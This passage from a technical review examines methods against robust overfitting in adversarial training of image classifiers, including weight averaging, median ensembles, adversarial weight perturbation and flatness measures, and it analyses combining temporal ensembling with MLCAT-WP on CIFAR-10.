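Under the exponential rule, the average changes less than the current weights because each update moves $\bar\theta$ by only $(1-\tau)(\theta-\bar\theta)$. With τ = 0.999, that is a thousandth of the distance to the current weights. If the weights jump one way and then back, the two movements nearly cancel in the average. If they drift steadily, the average follows with a delay of about 1,000 steps. Weight averaging therefore removes noise from training well, but it can only postpone a lasting decline.

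Izmailov and colleagues explain the benefit of averaging weights geometrically. With a constant or cyclical learning rate, the weights move around the edge of a region of good solutions without reaching its centre. Their average lies nearer the centre, where the loss is flatter. The training loss there is often slightly worse, but test accuracy on CIFAR-100 improved by more than 1.3 points. A flat region helps because the training and test loss surfaces do not line up exactly, and a point near the centre of such a region keeps a low loss despite the shift between them.

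Weight averaging also approximates a conventional ensemble. If the network's outputs changed linearly with its weights, averaging the weights of several checkpoints would give the same outputs as averaging their predictions. Rebuffi and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that adversarially trained networks tend to be locally linear. But that property usually refers to linearity in the input, whereas the approximation requires linearity in the weights, which is plausible only for checkpoints with similar weights.

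Batch normalisation layers rescale the signals inside the network using means and standard deviations gathered during training. These statistics depend on the network's weights, so Izmailov and colleagues recompute them by running the training data once more through the averaged network. In adversarial training, this pass can use clean or perturbed images, and a fair comparison should make the same choice for every averaged model.

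### How far weight averaging helps

Gowal, Qin and colleagues tested exponential averaging with a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020). With τ = 0.9975, robust accuracy rose from 50.80% to 52.31% under the same kind of combined attack that Rebuffi and colleagues later used, while clean accuracy barely changed. A shorter average, with τ = 0.95, gave 50.46%, no better than no averaging. They stopped every run early, so the 1.5-point gain is in addition to any gain from early stopping. The averaged model also stayed at its peak for about 25 epochs, so the choice of checkpoint mattered less.

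Models with averaged weights still overfit. In the runs of Rebuffi and colleagues, the averaged model lost robustness after the learning rate dropped, and they point out that an exponential average gives older weights less and less influence. With τ = 0.999 and batches of 512 images, their average mostly reflected about the last ten epochs. Training continued for more than 130 epochs after the drop, so the final average came almost entirely from the overfitted phase.

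Averaging weights over too much of training can reduce robust accuracy. With their standard augmentation, Rebuffi and colleagues found the highest robust accuracy at τ = 0.9925, and a longer average lowered it. They see a trade-off between the benefit of combining varied checkpoints and the harm of including degraded ones. Weight averaging should therefore help more when another method keeps the individual checkpoints robust, as they found with some forms of augmentation.

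### Taking the median of past weights

In *MEAT*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2024) take the median of each weight across checkpoints instead of the mean. They argue that overfitting produces extreme values in some weights, which distort a mean but not a median. If five checkpoints have the values 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.90 for one weight, the mean is 0.27 and the median is 0.12.

Median-ensemble adversarial training begins ensembling at epoch 60 of a 120-epoch run. It takes the median of each weight over all checkpoints collected since then, and recomputes the batch-normalisation statistics. Unlike a mean, an exact median requires storing all of the checkpoints, and sixty checkpoints of a network with 36 million weights would take about 9 GB.

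They tested it with a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, alongside weight averaging and SEAT, an earlier self-ensemble method that uses an exponential average.

| Method | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last | Clean, best | Clean, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 45.62% | 41.99% | 85.23% | 80.50% |
| Weight averaging | 52.79% | 49.88% | 86.57% | 84.21% |
| SEAT | 54.82% | 47.95% | 86.02% | 87.55% |
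| Median ensemble | 55.20% | 54.26% | 87.38% | 88.50% |

The median ensemble finished 12.3 points above plain training, but that baseline looks weak. Its best score is below the 47.74% that Dong and colleagues reached with the much smaller ResNet-18, and Gowal and colleagues reported 51.18% for a plain network of the same depth and width. Clean accuracy in the plain run also fell by almost five points, whereas it usually rises a little during robust overfitting on CIFAR-10.

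The median ensemble beat SEAT by 0.4 points at the best checkpoint and by 6.3 at the last, so its main advantage is that it loses less robustness over a long run. The median may not be the only reason, because the ensemble's window also keeps early checkpoints that fade from SEAT's exponential average. Averaging weights equally across checkpoints would separate these two effects, but Hu and colleagues describe their weight-averaging baseline as exponential in one place and equally weighted in another. On CIFAR-100, the median ensemble still fell from 30.64% to 27.42%.

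### Feeding the average back into training

Liu, Yang and colleagues do let the average influence training, in a method they call parameter interpolation. At the end of epoch n, they blend the new weights $\theta_n$ with the blended weights from the previous epoch and start the next epoch from the result:

$$\theta'_n=\lambda_n\,\theta'_{n-1}+(1-\lambda_n)\,\theta_n,\qquad \lambda_n=\frac{n+1}{n+10}$$

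*Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* (2020) had already proposed replacing the network's weights with their average after each epoch. The newer method increases the share of the old weights, λ, as training proceeds, from 0.18 after the first epoch to 0.55 after the tenth and 0.93 after the 120th. Liu, Yang and colleagues want the network to learn quickly at first and its decision boundary to change slowly later.

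Each epoch starts from the blended weights, so if an epoch moves the weights by $\Delta_n$, blending keeps only $(1-\lambda_n)\Delta_n$. By epoch 120, that is 7% of the movement. If every epoch produced the same movement, the last 60 epochs would together move the weights only as far as five or six epochs without blending. Interpolation therefore acts much like an additional cut in the learning rate between epochs. Part of its benefit may come from keeping the weights from moving far enough to overfit, which would make it partly a substitute for early stopping.

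The ResNet-18 gains in the previous section were measured with an added penalty on the outputs. Liu, Yang and colleagues also tested interpolation alone with a Wide ResNet. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 48.77% to 52.80% under PGD-20, but only from 47.78% to 48.35% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack rose much more, from 23.99% to 29.47%. Interpolation raised the AutoAttack accuracy of TRADES on CIFAR-10 by 3.35 points, so the small gain over plain training on that dataset may partly reflect an unusual baseline score.

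### Adding early stopping to each method

The table below shows the previous section's calculation for these methods. Gains are in AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, measured against the last checkpoint of plain training in the same paper.

| Method | Stopping alone | Method alone | Sum of the two | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal ensembling (Dong and colleagues) | 5.90 | 7.78 | 13.68 | 8.75 |
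| Weight averaging (Hu and colleagues) | 3.63 | 7.89 | 11.52 | 10.80 |
| SEAT (Hu and colleagues) | 3.63 | 5.96 | 9.59 | 12.83 |
| Median ensemble (Hu and colleagues) | 3.63 | 12.27 | 15.90 | 13.21 |

The gains from temporal ensembling and early stopping overlap heavily, with the combination gaining about five points less than the sum of their separate gains. Combining SEAT with early stopping gains about three points more than the sum. The SEAT result fits how exponential averaging works, since the average smooths out noise near the peak but later follows the weights into overfitting, so early stopping still helps.

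The exact figures for the three averaging methods depend on Hu and colleagues' odd baseline, which lost only 3.6 points between its best and last checkpoints. If it had lost 5.9 points, as in Dong and colleagues' main result, and the other scores had stayed the same, weight averaging would have fallen three points short of the sum and SEAT would have exceeded it by only one, but the order of the methods would not change. An exponential average suits someone who can choose the checkpoint, while temporal ensembling or a median is safer for someone who has to use the last one.

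## Weight perturbation: training for flat minima

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) trains directly for a flatter region of the loss, which averaging past weights tends to reach only as a by-product. Before each update, the trainer shifts the weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss, then computes the update at the shifted weights. On CIFAR-10, AWP removes most of the late fall in robustness and raises the peak, and it adds about 8% to training time. It is less clear that AWP works because of flatness.

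### Flatness of the loss with respect to the weights

The loss is flat at a set of weights if small changes to the weights barely raise it, and sharp if such changes raise it quickly. Near a minimum, moving the weights a distance r in a direction with curvature λ raises the loss by about ½λr². With r = 0.1, a curvature of 1 adds 0.005 to the loss and a curvature of 100 adds 0.5. The curvatures in the steepest directions are the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

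Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, examined flatness by moving a network's weights along a random direction and plotting the adversarial loss, running PGD again at each point. Earlier researchers had reused adversarial images made for the unshifted network, which are weaker against a shifted one, and had found no clear link between flatness and robustness on unseen images.

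With fresh attacks, sharpness and robust overfitting were clearly linked. In a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 was most robust at epoch 103, and its loss was flat up to that point. The loss then sharpened steadily, while the gap between training and test robustness grew to 41 points. A cosine schedule delayed the change until about epoch 120, and a cyclic one until about epoch 175. In each run the loss sharpened as the gap opened, but a third process, such as the fitting of hard images, could be causing both.

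### How AWP works

AWP adds a second maximum to the usual training problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{v}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_{\theta+v}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)\qquad\text{with}\quad \|v_l\|\le\gamma\,\|\theta_l\|\ \text{ for every layer } l$$

Each image has its own perturbation $\delta_i$, but all the images in a batch share one weight perturbation v. The limit γ is relative to the size of each layer's weights, because typical weights differ greatly between layers. The effect of a fixed limit would also depend on arbitrary scaling, since multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every prediction of a ReLU network unchanged.

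For each batch, the trainer does the following:

1. Perturb the images with ten steps of PGD against the current weights θ.
2. Compute the gradient $g_l$ of the average loss for each layer, and set $v_l=\gamma\,\|\theta_l\|\,g_l/\|g_l\|$. This moves the layer uphill as far as the limit allows.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss again on the same perturbed images, now at the shifted weights θ + v.
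4. Undo the shift and apply the new gradient to the original weights.

With learning rate η and batch loss ρ, the update is

$$\theta\leftarrow(\theta+v)-\eta\,\nabla\rho(\theta+v)-v\;=\;\theta-\eta\,\nabla\rho(\theta+v).$$

If γ = 0.01 and a layer's weights have norm 10, the shift for that layer has length 0.1. The trainer discards the shift after each batch, so it affects the network only through the gradient. For a small shift, the highest loss within the limit is approximately

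$$\rho(\theta)+\gamma\sum_l\|\theta_l\|\,\|\nabla_{\theta_l}\rho(\theta)\|,$$

so AWP acts roughly like a penalty on large batch gradients.

Step 2 adds one forward and backward pass to the eleven that PGD-10 training already needs, so it should add about 9% more computation. Wu, Xia and Wang measured about 8% more training time. Taking five or ten steps to find v made almost no difference to robustness, and alternating between the image and weight perturbations helped only slightly.

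The direction of the perturbation matters a great deal. Random weight perturbations had to be as large as the weights themselves, 200 times AWP's limit, to flatten the loss as much as AWP with γ = 0.005. At that size they made the network hard to train, and smaller ones brought almost no gain in robustness.

### What AWP gains

Wu, Xia and Wang compared plain adversarial training with AWP on three datasets, using a ResNet-18 and five runs each. They attacked with PGD-20.

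| Dataset | Method | Robust, best | Robust, last | Clean, best | Clean, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Plain | 53.36% | 44.49% | 92.18% | 89.85% |
| SVHN | AWP | 59.12% | 55.87% | 93.85% | 92.59% |
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 52.79% | 44.44% | 85.57% | 84.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | AWP | 55.39% | 54.73% | 82.00% | 81.11% |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain | 27.22% | 20.82% | 56.33% | 54.61% |
| CIFAR-100 | AWP | 30.71% | 30.28% | 54.19% | 54.39% |

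AWP therefore adds 2.6 points of robust accuracy to early stopping on CIFAR-10, 3.5 on CIFAR-100 and 5.8 on SVHN. The standard deviation between runs was at most 0.4 points, so these gains are not noise. In the same setting, mixup and cutout again only matched early stopping.

The CIFAR-10 gain comes with a loss of about 3.5 points of clean accuracy. The loss at the best checkpoint may be exaggerated, because the plain network's clean accuracy of 85.57% is unusually high for an early-stopped ResNet-18. Dong and colleagues measured 83.8%, and Rice and colleagues 81.8%.

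Wu, Xia and Wang report the same 55.39% for γ = 0.01 in one experiment and for γ = 0.005 in another, so anyone reproducing the main result should tune γ instead of copying it.

### Early stopping on top of AWP

The next table compares the gains from early stopping and from AWP with the gain from using both, in points over the last checkpoint of plain training. The PGD-20 rows come from the results above, and the AutoAttack row from *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*.

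| Dataset and attack | Stopping alone | AWP alone | Sum of the two | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, PGD-20 | 8.87 | 11.38 | 20.25 | 14.63 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | 8.35 | 10.29 | 18.64 | 10.95 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-20 | 6.40 | 9.46 | 15.86 | 9.89 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 5.91 | 7.61 | 13.52 | 7.86 |

In every row, combining AWP with early stopping gains 6 to 8 points less than the sum of their separate gains. AWP and early stopping mostly recover the same lost robustness, although AWP recovers more of it. Under AutoAttack, AWP adds about 2 points to early stopping on CIFAR-10.

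Whether AWP still needs early stopping depends on the dataset. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) is inconsistent on this. Its text describes early stopping as still necessary because AWP reduces robust overfitting without avoiding it, but a figure caption lists AWP among the methods that avoid it. In the paper's CIFAR-10 runs, early stopping lowered AWP's error under AutoAttack from 54.3% to 53.6%, a difference of seven images out of 1,000. The paper also reports that AWP did not prevent overfitting when the perturbation was too weak.

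With a well-chosen γ, early stopping adds well under a point on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but 3.3 points on SVHN. When Wu, Xia and Wang switched to an ℓ2 attacker on SVHN, the AWP network lost 4.8 points between its best and last checkpoints, while the plain network lost 1.8. In a comparison that includes SVHN, AWP's checkpoint should therefore be chosen the same way as every other method's.

### Why a large γ lowers accuracy

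A higher γ flattens the loss and narrows the gap between training and test robustness, but past some point it lowers both kinds of robustness. In Wu, Xia and Wang's CIFAR-10 runs, γ = 0.02 gave the flattest loss and the smallest gap, but lower robustness on both training and test images.

For example, suppose training could end at any of three solutions, and the trainer picks the one with the lowest loss after the worst shift of length r. That loss is the loss at the solution plus ½λr².

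| Solution | Loss without a shift | Curvature λ | Worst loss, r = 0.02 | Worst loss, r = 0.05 | Worst loss, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.60 | 200 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 4.60 |
| Moderately flat | 0.80 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 1.20 |
| Very flat | 1.10 | 2 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.14 |

The smallest weight perturbation still favours the sharp solution, and the middle one favours the moderately flat solution. The largest favours the very flat solution, whose loss hardly changes under perturbation because it has learned too little from the images.

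Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, found the same pattern when they varied the perturbation from zero to eight times its usual size. Small perturbations raised the best robust accuracy somewhat, and large ones lowered it sharply. They suggest that resisting weight changes uses capacity that the network could have used to resist image changes.

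They conclude that AWP helps mainly by suppressing robust overfitting. Their CIFAR-10 figures fit this, since AWP leads plain training by 9.6 points at the last checkpoint but by only 3.2 at the best checkpoint. The remaining 3.2 points may also come from reduced overfitting. Early stopping ends training when robustness on the training images is only about 60%, whereas a network that does not overfit can keep learning in later epochs.

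### The case against small-loss examples

Plain AWP perturbs the weights to raise the loss of the whole batch. MLCAT-WP perturbs them to raise the loss of only the examples that the network already fits. It comes from experiments in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, by largely the same group as *Robust Weight Perturbation*, and is the form of weight perturbation tested alongside temporal ensembling in the next section.

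The group first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbation limits from 0 to 10/255. Weak attacks again produced no robust overfitting, and most training images had a small loss. Stronger attacks produced overfitting and a mixture of small and large losses. Either kind of image could be causing the overfitting, since large-loss images were rare in the runs without it and small-loss images seemed unexpected under a strong attack.

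To find out, they fixed the limit at 8/255 and removed training images by loss:

- Removing images with a large loss from about epoch 100 left the overfitting largely unchanged.
- Removing images with a small loss from the start of training eliminated it.
- When they separated the images that already had a small loss before epoch 100 from those that reached one later, the later group caused most of the overfitting.

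The first result counts against Dong and colleagues' view that memorised hard images are to blame. The third is easier to reconcile with that view, because those images were harder earlier in training. Besides cleaning up the training set, removing an image whenever its loss falls below a threshold prevents the network from fitting it much beyond that threshold. The experiments are therefore good evidence that robust overfitting requires close fitting late in training, but weaker evidence about which images cause it.

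Discarding images leaves fewer to learn from, so the group kept them and raised their loss instead. They called this minimum loss constrained adversarial training, or MLCAT. In the weight-perturbation version, the trainer computes the uphill direction only from images whose adversarial loss $\ell_i$ is at or below a threshold $\ell_{\min}$:

$$v\ \propto\ \nabla_\theta\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\ell_i\le \ell_{\min}]\;\ell_i,\qquad \|v\|=\gamma\,\|\theta\|$$

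MLCAT-WP then computes the loss at the shifted weights θ + v for the small-loss images and at θ for the others. Images with a large loss usually have larger gradients, so they tend to determine the direction of the perturbation in AWP, but they have no influence on it in MLCAT-WP.

The threshold for a small loss is 1.5 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 4.0 on CIFAR-100. Both values are loose. A cross-entropy loss of 1.5 means the network gives the correct class a probability of about 22%, and a loss of 4.0 means about 2%. Random guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 1% on CIFAR-100. Many "small-loss" images could therefore still be misclassified, and MLCAT-WP acts on much more than the easiest part of the training set. Raising the threshold above 1.5 on CIFAR-10 lowered robustness and sometimes made training collapse.

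The published CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 also include a version that scales each loss below the threshold up to the threshold instead of perturbing the weights.

| Method | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 52.29% | 44.43% | 47.99% | 42.08% |
| AWP | 55.54% | 54.64% | 49.94% | 49.69% |
| MLCAT-WP | 58.48% | 57.65% | 50.70% | 50.32% |
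| MLCAT with loss scaling | 56.90% | 56.87% | 28.12% | 26.93% |

MLCAT-WP beats AWP by 2.9 points at the best checkpoint under PGD-20, but by only 0.8 under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy at the last checkpoint is 84.8%, against 84.7% for plain training. Loss scaling has almost no gap between its best and last checkpoints, but its robust accuracy falls to 28% under AutoAttack, far below plain training.

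### Robust Weight Perturbation

Yu and colleagues tested the small-loss explanation by changing which images AWP used to find its perturbation. Using only small-loss images eliminated robust overfitting, while using only large-loss images did not suppress it and lowered robust accuracy. This is a cleaner test than removing images, because the network still trains on every image.

On CIFAR-10, Robust Weight Perturbation selects images with a loss of at most 1.7 and takes up to ten steps to find the perturbation. It checks the losses again after each step and stops once every image's loss is above 1.7. Unlike MLCAT-WP as published, it then computes the training loss of the whole batch at the perturbed weights. With a ResNet-18, it reached 58.55% accuracy under PGD-20 at the best checkpoint and 58.01% at the last, very close to MLCAT-WP.

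Robust Weight Perturbation's advantage over AWP also depends on the attack. With a Wide ResNet, it led AWP by 4.3 points under PGD-20 but by 0.8 under C&W, an attack that maximises a different loss. Some of the lead may come from extra computation, since robustness kept improving up to about seven perturbation steps. Ten steps would add as many as ten forward and backward passes to the usual eleven, nearly doubling the computation, whereas AWP adds one.

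The MLCAT-WP and Robust Weight Perturbation papers report identical AWP baselines for PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, down to the standard deviations. The two methods' gains over AWP therefore do not independently confirm each other.

### Is flatness the reason?

Several methods flatten the loss even though they weren't designed to. Wu, Xia and Wang found that early stopping, TRADES and training with extra unlabelled images all gave a flatter loss than plain training, and a smaller gap between training and test robustness. The early-stopped network had the flattest loss, but it was not the most robust on test images because it had not learned the training images well enough. They concluded that flatness improves test robustness only if the network also becomes sufficiently robust on its training images.

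Stutz and colleagues replaced visual inspection with measurements on a much wider range of methods. Their average-case measure is the mean rise in adversarial loss over ten random weight shifts, limited in every layer to half the norm of that layer's weights. Their worst-case measure uses PGD to find a harmful shift of less than a thousandth of that norm. On both measures, a lower value means a flatter loss. The table gives some of their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with flatness measured at the end of training.

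| Method | Average-case | Worst-case | Robust error, last | Robust error, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 1.20 | 48.9% | 48.9% |
| AWP | 0.35 | 2.68 | 54.3% | 53.6% |
| Label noise | 0.33 | 0.93 | 56.2% | 55.5% |
| TRADES | 0.57 | 2.25 | 56.7% | 53.4% |
| Entropy-SGD | 0.28 | 1.80 | 58.6% | 56.9% |
| Weight averaging | 1.28 | 5.98 | 60.0% | 53.0% |
| Plain training | 1.21 | 6.48 | 62.8% | 54.6% |

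Across all the models in the study, the correlation between average-case flatness and adversarial test loss was 0.85. For worst-case flatness it was only 0.54, although AWP optimises against worst-case shifts in the weights. AWP did make models flatter by both measures. But Entropy-SGD, an optimiser that seeks wide valleys in the loss, produced the flattest model in the main comparison by the average-case measure and ranked only tenth of nineteen in final robust error.

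The high correlation is with loss, which depends on both the confidence and the correctness of predictions. A network that makes less confident predictions can have a lower adversarial loss, and its loss may also change less when the weights move. Some of the correlation could therefore reflect confidence. Stutz and colleagues found that, when the adversarial loss is high, reducing it often barely changes robust accuracy.

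Early stopping also removes most of the advantage of the flat methods. Stutz and colleagues sorted their models into three groups by robust error at the end of training, and the groups averaged 54.3%, 58.7% and 61.0%. With early stopping, the averages were 53.6%, 56.0% and 54.4%, so the worst and least flat group nearly caught up with the best. A flat loss at the end of training is a good sign that a method has avoided robust overfitting, but it doesn't reliably show how robust the method was at its best point in training. Small differences between single methods mean little because the study tested on only 1,000 images.

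### Problems with measuring flatness

Some measures of flatness change even when the network's predictions do not. Stutz and colleagues rescaled the weights of their plain network without affecting its robustness, but its largest Hessian eigenvalue changed from 1,990 to 505 when they scaled one way and to 7,936 when they scaled the other. Their measures avoid this problem by limiting each layer's perturbation relative to the size of its weights, as AWP does.

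Relative limits do not remove every such problem. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, examined a flatness score computed from the last layer of a classifier. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class leaves all predictions unchanged but can make this score arbitrarily large. Other researchers had used the score to certify robustness, and Opazo built a case where the loss rose more than 210 times as much as the certificate's formula allowed.

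Opazo's criticism is of that score, not of AWP. AWP shares part of the weakness in principle, because adding a common vector can increase the last layer's norm and therefore the shift that γ allows. But the effect should be small, since Opazo found that the redundant component made up only about 2% of the squared norm in ten CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on fixed features.

Theoretical results also give reason for caution about flatness as a general explanation. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) shows that, in convex problems, a flat minimum of the training loss can still do poorly on new data. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) finds that, in its setting, a guarantee covering all minima below a sharpness limit becomes vacuous once that limit is high enough. Neither result concerns adversarial training of image classifiers, but both make it risky to treat a flat loss alone as evidence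 of robustness.

### Curvature after the learning-rate drop

Xu and Zhang (2026), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, offer a more specific account that links curvature to the timing of robust overfitting. With learning rate η and momentum κ, training is stable only in directions whose curvature λ satisfies

$$\lambda<\frac{2(1+\kappa)}{\eta}.$$

With the usual momentum of 0.9, the sharpness limit is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1, 380 at 0.01 and 3,800 at 0.001. A high learning rate therefore keeps the network out of sharp regions, and each drop in the rate lets it enter sharper ones.

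Their upper bound on the expected adversarial loss on new data includes the term $\tfrac12\sum_i\lambda_i\sigma_i^2$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the weights in the direction with curvature $\lambda_i$. When the learning rate drops, the weights fluctuate less and this term falls at once, which matches the sudden rise in test robustness. The curvatures then grow. In plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the largest curvatures increased about fourfold between epochs 100 and 150, while the gradient noise doubled. The term rose again as test robustness declined.

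AWP limited the growth in curvature and noise. However, its training loss stayed high, and the terms of the bound that measure how far the weights are from a good fit gradually grew. Xu and Zhang take this as a sign that AWP may underfit because it penalises curvature too heavily. They also argue that a network cannot reach a low adversarial loss while being flat in every direction, because it needs a few steep directions to resist changes to the image. They recommend a penalty that excludes those directions.

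The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. Xu and Zhang estimate at most the twenty largest curvatures of a network with millions of weights, and eigenvalues of this kind changed when Stutz and colleagues rescaled their network. But rescaling probably does not explain the difference between AWP and plain training, because Wu, Xia and Wang found smaller weights in the deeper layers of AWP networks, and shrinking the weights raised the largest eigenvalue in the rescaling test.

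Underfitting would also explain why MLCAT-WP and Robust Weight Perturbation improve on AWP, since both perturb the weights only once images reach a fairly low loss. Underfitting is a particular risk when combining AWP with a method such as temporal ensembling, which also limits how closely the model fits the training images. The best γ for the combination may be smaller than for AWP alone.

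## Testing temporal ensembling and weight perturbation together

On CIFAR-10, temporal ensembling and the weight perturbation method MLCAT-WP each raise a ResNet-18's final accuracy under AutoAttack from about 42% to about 50%. If those gains added up, the two methods together would reach about 58%. Hameed and Buesser reported a test of the combination in a poster for a NeurIPS 2022 workshop on machine learning safety. It reached 50.5%, half a percentage point more than MLCAT-WP alone. At the best checkpoint, the difference was a quarter of a point.

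### Four arms and three calculations

Testing two methods separately and together takes at least four training configurations, or arms. In the table, a stands for robust accuracy. All four values of a must come from the same attack and the same kind of checkpoint.

| | Without method B | With method B |
|---|---|---|
| Without method A | $a_0$ | $a_B$ |
| With method A | $a_A$ | $a_{AB}$ |

Three quantities follow from these four scores:

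| Quantity | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Additive prediction | $a_A+a_B-a_0$ | What would the combination score if each method added as many points with the other as without it? |
| Interaction | $a_{AB}-(a_A+a_B-a_0)$ | Does one method's gain depend on whether the other is in use? |
| Gain over the better method | $a_{AB}-\max(a_A,a_B)$ | Is it worth using both? |

Combining two methods can be useful even if their interaction is negative. When both help on their own, the combination's gain over the better one equals the smaller of their separate gains plus the interaction. With separate gains of 6 and 7 points and an interaction of −2, the combination still beats the better method by 4 points.

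A positive interaction can also have no practical value. Dong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on SVHN in four ways that form a complete set of arms. Under AutoAttack, the best checkpoints scored 46.61% with plain training, 51.44% with temporal ensembling, 40.36% with TRADES and 51.45% with TRADES plus temporal ensembling. TRADES alone lowered accuracy by 6.25 points, so the additive prediction was 45.19% and the interaction was +6.26 points. This happened because temporal ensembling made up for the harm done by TRADES, but the combination beat temporal ensembling alone by only 0.01 points.

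Drug researchers face the same distinctions. Foucquier and Guedj (2015), in *Analysis of drug combinations*, point out that beating the better single drug is very limited evidence of synergy, which requires beating the sum of the two drugs' effects. Van Deun, Thorrez and colleagues (2015), in *Not Just a Sum?*, define "antagonism" as a combined effect smaller than the sum of two effective treatments' separate effects. By that definition, two training methods can be antagonistic even if their combination clearly beats each of them, so reporting the numbers is less misleading than using the label.

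An experiment without an arm for method A alone can measure what A adds to B, but not the interaction between them, because that also requires measuring what A gains without B.

### Why the gains should overlap

Suppose that over a long training run, a network stops correctly classifying 60 of every 1,000 test images under attack. Method A alone saves 50 of them and method B alone saves 45. If the methods only prevent this loss, the combination can save at most 60, which is 35 fewer than the sum. The interaction is then at most −3.5 percentage points, even if A and B work in completely different ways, because together they can't save more images than would have been lost.

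Combining a method with itself shows what complete overlap looks like. If early stopping gains 5.4 points, applying it twice selects the same checkpoint and still gains 5.4. The additive prediction is 10.8, so the interaction is −5.4. In general, if the method with the smaller gain adds nothing to the other, the interaction equals minus that smaller gain. Foucquier and Guedj describe a similar thought experiment, in which someone divides one drug between two tubes and treats them as two drugs. They use it to show that adding effects can give the wrong prediction when a drug's effect is not proportional to its dose.

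Both methods can be applied at different strengths, set by the weight on the ensembling penalty and the size γ of the weight perturbation. A four-arm experiment tests one strength of each, so it can show that their gains overlap at those settings but not that they would overlap at every pair of settings.

### Points or shares of errors

The additive prediction assumes that a method adds a fixed number of points. Another reasonable assumption is that it removes a fixed share of the errors. With robust errors $e = 100\%-a$, the prediction for the combination becomes

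$$e_{AB}=\frac{e_A\,e_B}{e_0}.$$

This corresponds to what pharmacologists call Bliss independence, in which each drug acts on whatever the other has left untreated.

The two assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose plain training reaches 40% robust accuracy, each method alone reaches 60%, and the combination reaches 75%. The additive prediction is 80%, so the combination falls 5 points short. But each method alone cuts the error from 60% to 40%, a reduction of one third. If adding the second method also removed a third of the remaining error, the error would be 26.7% and the accuracy 73.3%. The combination beats that prediction by 1.7 points.

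Walter and Belo (2023) point out in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* that if two treatments don't interact on one scale, they do interact on another. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results. For robust overfitting, the choice usually matters little. The additive and multiplicative predictions differ by the product of the separate gains divided by the baseline error, which is less than a percentage point when both gains are around 7 points and the error is above 50%.

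### The case for combining these two methods

Hameed and Buesser started from two conflicting explanations of robust overfitting. Temporal ensembling targets hard examples, while MLCAT-WP targets small-loss ones. If both explanations are partly right, each method addresses only one cause of overfitting, so combining them should help.

The way the methods work also suggests that combining them could help. MLCAT-WP uses one weight perturbation for all the small-loss examples in a batch, and *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* acknowledges that this does not guarantee raising every example's loss above the threshold. Temporal ensembling uses a separate target for each image, so it could help with images whose loss stays below the threshold.

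The main reason to doubt that the gains add up is that the two methods may target many of the same images, since a hard image has a small loss once the network has memorised it. Lee and colleagues provide some evidence that fitting the hardest images does require memorisation. They removed the 5,000 hardest images from CIFAR-10 and trained a network on the other 45,000, and it had 0% accuracy on the removed images. A network that classifies these images correctly has therefore probably learned them one by one.

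*On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting* (2023) describes a similar change in ordinary training. When overfitting began, the proportion of training examples with a loss below 0.2 (a probability above about 82% for the right class) suddenly rose by 20%. In adversarial training, networks became confident about the clean and perturbed versions of an image at the same time.

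Temporal ensembling and MLCAT-WP would both act when the network suddenly starts to fit an image. Suppose the network's prediction for an image still has low confidence at epoch 90. After the learning rate drops, the network starts to fit the image and its loss falls. Temporal ensembling penalises the new confidence because the running average of past predictions is still low in confidence. MLCAT-WP perturbs the weights to push the loss back up because the image now counts as small-loss. The two methods come from opposite explanations of robust overfitting, but they have much the same effect on this image at the same time.

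### The CIFAR-10 result

Hameed and Buesser trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with five runs of each configuration. They compared plain adversarial training, temporal ensembling, MLCAT-WP, and both methods together. They selected the best checkpoint on test images, which slightly inflates the accuracy of every configuration. The table shows mean accuracies on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, followed by the three calculations.

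| | Last checkpoint | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 42.64% | 48.04% |
| Temporal ensembling | 48.95% | 49.99% |
| MLCAT-WP | 49.96% | 50.43% |
| Both | 50.46% | 50.67% |
| Additive prediction | 56.27% | 52.38% |
| Interaction (points) | −5.81 | −1.71 |
| Gain over MLCAT-WP alone (points) | 0.50 | 0.24 |

At the last checkpoint, plain training reaches 42.64%. Temporal ensembling improves on this by 6.31 points and MLCAT-WP by 7.32. If the gains added up fully, the combination would reach 56.27%, but it falls 5.81 points short. Complete overlap would have made the shortfall 6.31 points, so about 92% of the smaller gain disappears when the methods are combined.

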